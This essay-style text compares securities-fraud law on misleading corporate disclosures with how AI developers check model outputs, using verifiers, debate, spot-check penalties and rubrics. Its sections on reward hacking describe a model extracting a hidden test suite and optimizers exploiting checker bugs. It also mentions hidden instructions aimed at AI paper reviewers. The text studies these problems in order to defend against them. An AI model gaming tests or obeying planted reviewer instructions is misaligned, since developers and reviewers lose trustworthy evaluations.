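Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts that would keep a company's statements from being misleading. According to *The Form of ESG Securities Fraud* (Todd, 2026), investors who sue must prove that the company made such a misstatement or omission, that it intended to deceive or was reckless, that the misstatement was connected to a trade, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a financial loss.

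A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts have decided that vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, usually isn't material. *Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2017) describes a case in which the telephone company Centel said that an auction was going "very smoothly" when bidders had shown disappointing interest. Shareholders sued and lost, because the court doubted that such a general remark would lead a reasonable investor to pay more for the stock. If Centel had falsely announced five firm offers, the shareholders would have had a much stronger case.

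A separate safe harbor protects forecasts if the company adds enough cautionary language. Companies are often safe from private lawsuits when they leave information out, too. Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) summarizes a Supreme Court ruling that investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if the SEC's rules for the MD&A required the information. They can still sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

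Liability therefore gives managers a strong reason not to invent a contract, but little reason to choose "declined" over "softened" or to put the bad news first. A court can check the company's records to see whether a contract exists, but it has no similar record of how gloomy a true paragraph should sound or where it belongs.

Tone can still affect the chance of being sued. Posner, in *Academic Research Shows that Excessive Optimism Can Backfire*, describes a comparison of 330 companies, half of which had been sued by shareholders for fraud. After a fall in the share price, companies that had used overly optimistic language in earnings releases were 75% more likely to face a suit. False claims that accompanied the optimism, rather than the optimism alone, may have provoked the suits. But a manager who expects even a weak lawsuit to be expensive has reason to moderate the tone. This fits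 Cao and colleagues' finding that companies in industries with many lawsuits adapted less to software.

### Cases over exaggerated AI

The SEC has applied these principles to companies that overstate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In its first such cases, in March 2024, it found that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have (SEC, 2024). Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

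BCLP's *Artificial Intelligence Stays in the SEC’s Cross Hairs* describes two later cases that went further. Destiny Robotics raised $141,000 by promising a humanoid home assistant far more capable than the one it could build, and Rimar was accused of exaggerating its use of AI in trading. Rimar's chief executive paid more than $460,000 and accepted a five-year ban from the securities industry, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

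The largest of these cases concerns Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement, when contract workers were entering many orders by hand. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds the allegation that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The firm calls this the first AI disclosure case to head toward trial and notes that the earlier settlements left the limits of liability unclear.

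Investigators could check all these claims against facts outside the text, such as who had entered Nate's orders. None of the cases was about upbeat wording. A case against an AI company may not involve AI washing. For example, the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concerns alleged misstatements about revenue projections, valuation and customer demand.

Enforcement is also slow and selective. Delphia's false statements began in 2019, five years before the settlement. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's total enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, though the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by such counts. In October, SEC enforcement director David Woodcock told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring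 AI corporate disclosures*).

Private lawsuits add to the risk. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts another 15 in those six months. The companies' market value fell by $385 billion when the alleged truth came out, which was 73% of the total for all new securities class actions. That figure measures share price falls, not losses proved in court. Shareholders rarely sue unless the price has fallen, so a company that exaggerates and then succeeds may never be sued.

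### Should tone count as material?

Bar-Hava argues that regulators should treat tone as "a material disclosure element" and monitor companies' choice of words as they monitor accounting choices. She reasons that software turns tone into scores that influence trading, so a company can mislead the market without making a false statement.

Courts excuse puffery because they assume investors ignore it. Osovsky tested this by asking four groups of about 110 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four companies. Some saw descriptions with puffery and others saw neutral versions. Puffery mostly made no difference, except when it sounded like a fact, such as a technology company's claim that it had been in touch with famous investors. But people may underestimate how they are influenced, or act differently from what they say. When a survey asked investors about statements that courts had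 dismissed as puffery, between 33% and 84% considered them material.

Both results are about people. A program that counts LM-negative words cannot ignore sales talk unless somebody programs it to, so the courts' assumption may fail for the readers Bar-Hava has in mind. This is a good reason to re-examine the assumption, but not yet to make companies liable for their tone. The funds chose the software and can correct it, and tone explained only a small part of share price movements in the studies of 10-Ks.

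A tone rule would also need a standard, because two honest managers can look at the same bad quarter and expect different things from the next one. If the SEC measured tone with a model, companies would write for that model, and managers might replace sincere optimism with whatever wording was safest. A narrower rule would work better. The SEC could require a company that calls its results "strong" to show the audited figure it means and the same figure for the previous year. Todd suggests another limited change for environmental and social claims, letting juries consider whether constant repetition makes a general statement important to investors.

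### Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

AI developers have verifiers that are faster and cheaper than an audit. They use these verifiers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each of a model's answers and the model trains on the results. The program may compare the answer with a reference answer, run the model's code on a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line.

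A reference answer takes little effort to use, but someone, often an expert, has to supply it first. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, senior engineers agreed on scores for only 15 of the 54 items, and a model tuned to match them scored the rest. Comparing a response with a reference answer also doesn't test the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full marks.

Test suites check what a program does, but only on the inputs they include, so a program can pass twenty tests by storing the twenty expected outputs. Proof checkers are much stricter because every step has to follow from the previous ones. But they can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and most everyday questions have no formal statement.

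Confident prose can't influence any of these checks, which removes the kind of gaming that affects LLM judges most. Gaming then shifts to whatever the checks miss. Suppose a model's honest attempts at hard coding problems succeed 60% of the time, and a rarely used trick passes the tests every time. The honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and the trick earns 1, so training makes the trick more common.

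Wrongly rejecting correct programs does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the tests reject a tenth of the correct programs, honest attempts still earn 0.54, far more than the zero that a wrong program earns. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this difference on tasks where software could determine exactly whether a decision was right and whether the model had reached it for the right reason. The researchers corrupted the reward in seven ways, each affecting one stage of the calculation. As the error grew, the damage rose 2.3 times as steeply when verifiers were too lenient as when they were too strict. Developers should therefore usually have the verifier reject doubtful answers, although a verifier that rejects nearly everything gives the model nothing to learn from.

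### How models exploit weak checks

Models trained on verifiable rewards still find these gaps. In METR's case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about a hidden test suite. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested realistic bugs in programs that check mathematics, code and the commands a model sends to other software. Several simple optimization methods exploited the bugs to earn high rewards for mostly incorrect answers. One needed only a limited number of queries to the checker and no access to its code. These were controlled experiments rather than full training runs, so they show that such bugs can be exploited but not how often a large model would find them.

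The recommended repair is fuzzing, which means feeding a checker many varied inputs before training starts and examining those it wrongly accepts. It helps to run a strict and a lenient version of the checker side by side and have a person review the cases where they disagree. Fuzzing costs far less than repeating a training run, but it finds only mistakes that the generated inputs happen to trigger, and someone still has to recognize that a wrongly accepted answer is wrong.

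A developer can also plant weaknesses, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does in tasks where an agent types commands into a computer. For example, a hidden solution file can trigger an alert if the agent reads it. The alert is reliable because it records an action and doesn't depend on how a judge interprets the agent's behavior. But this approach covers only the planted weaknesses, and an agent that recognized them could avoid them and cheat elsewhere.

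Wahi went further and limited the LLM judge to an advisory role in which it can't overrule mechanical checks. In his system, one component proposes a change to an agent's instructions, and another applies it only if it passes the mechanical checks and the judge approves. The system keeps the change only if the agent's pass rate doesn't fall. The agents can't reach saved answers, and the tests deliberately include a few cases that no agent could pass without cheating, like the one that exposed the earlier copying.

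This arrangement blocks the simplest ways of cheating, but it takes considerable work to build, and the judge still decides what the mechanical checks can't, such as whether a new rule is general or just memorizes an example. The component that proposes changes gets up to three attempts and retains the judge's objections, so it can learn to satisfy the judge without solving the problem.

### Questions the writer can't prepare for

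An analyst on an earnings call can ask why inventory rose while sales fell, and the manager has only seconds to prepare an answer. This may be why unscripted answers have stayed informative. The call takes some of the executives' and analysts' time. The analyst also has to know what to ask, and the manager can decline to answer.

Follow-up questions to an author work in much the same way. If a reviewer asks how many participants dropped out of an experiment, someone who invented the data has to invent a number that fits the rest. But a model can compose a fluent answer at once, so time pressure won't expose it. Questions are more useful if the answer can be checked, such as the page of a source or an intermediate result in a calculation. A developer can also put the same question to several separate copies of the model. Contradictions between their answers reveal a problem, though the copies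 may also agree on a false answer.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether questioning helps a judge who knows less than the writer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. When they questioned a single expert who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time, they got 74% of the questions right. When two experts argued for opposing answers, they got 84% right. An opponent who has read the story knows which question will expose a false claim, so the judge doesn't have to guess.

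Debates between language models have produced similar results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges answered 88% of such questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations, which gave the judges a small verifier.

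Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again did better than questioning one model that argued for an assigned answer. But it beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and the results on other tasks were mixed. Debate therefore seems best suited to disputes about a long document or codebase that the judge doesn't have time to read. The models in these experiments are now old, and they weren't trained for long against their judge. A debater trained longer against its judge might learn to win by style, as other writers do.

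### Spot checks and the size of the penalty

Experts can check a random sample of texts when checking all of them would cost too much. The sample has to be random because writers would otherwise take care only with the texts they expected somebody to check. A penalty then discourages gaming if

penalty > gain from gaming ÷ chance of being caught.

Suppose hidden instructions to AI reviewers would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 40%, an expected gain of 0.1 accepted papers. If experts check a tenth of the papers and recognize half of the manipulated ones they see, a manipulated paper has a 5% chance of being caught.

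| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed, in accepted papers |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 0.1 |
| 25% | more than 0.4 |
| 5% | more than 2 |
| 1% | more than 10 |

If the conference rejects a manipulated paper, its author loses a 40% chance of acceptance, or an average of 0.4 accepted papers. That loss is enough to deter cheating only if the conference catches more than a quarter of the cheats. If it catches only 5%, it would also have to ban the author for long enough to lose another 1.6 accepted papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning can enforce its ban on hidden instructions with far less effort than a rule against exaggerated results would take, because software can search every submission for invisible text.

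Large penalties also make false accusations more serious, so a conference should reserve such penalties for cases with clear evidence, such as hidden text, and let authors respond first.

By the same arithmetic, making a company repay its gains is a weak deterrent. A founder who has a 10% chance of being caught and would then return all the money loses only a tenth of it on average. Prison sentences, industry bans and fines on top of the repayment deter more.

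In training, the developer can subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that fails an audit, and the model can't avoid it by appealing or going bankrupt. But a huge penalty may not make up for infrequent audits. Some training algorithms divide each answer's distance from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the scores. In a group of eight answers, this means none can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty. If answers with unsupported claims normally score one standard deviation above average, the developer would have to catch roughly 28% of them to remove the average benefit of making such claims.

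*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers some early evidence that audits help. In simple simulated problems where a model makes one choice at a time, the researchers used audits to correct the direction of training. Wrongly rewarded answers became less common and correct ones more common. This supports the idea behind Prediction 3, that false text spreads less when it is penalized. However, the audits corrected the training signal and weren't a threat the model could anticipate.

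### Tasks without a verifier

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, including research proposals, legal strategy, medical advice and most essays. Some of these can be checked only later. An experiment shows whether a proposal was sound, and next year's earnings show whether a manager's optimism was justified, but a developer can't wait a year for each training reward. Late results can still show whether the judge's past scores predicted the outcomes.

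A common substitute is to split the task into a rubric of narrow questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and have a language model check each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak checker agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the strong one agreed on 92%.

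With the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. In one comparison, the panel's score for the model trained with the weak checker peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. The score for the model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. The panel still rejected some of the criteria that the strong checker had newly credited. The strong checker also costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

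A rubric can make parts of a task checkable. Software can confirm that a cited source exists and that a quotation is accurate, and an expert can spot-check whether the source supports the claim. Whether the proposal as a whole is good remains a matter of judgment, so a developer can pay experts to grade a random sample throughout training and stop training when their grades no longer rise with the LLM judge's.
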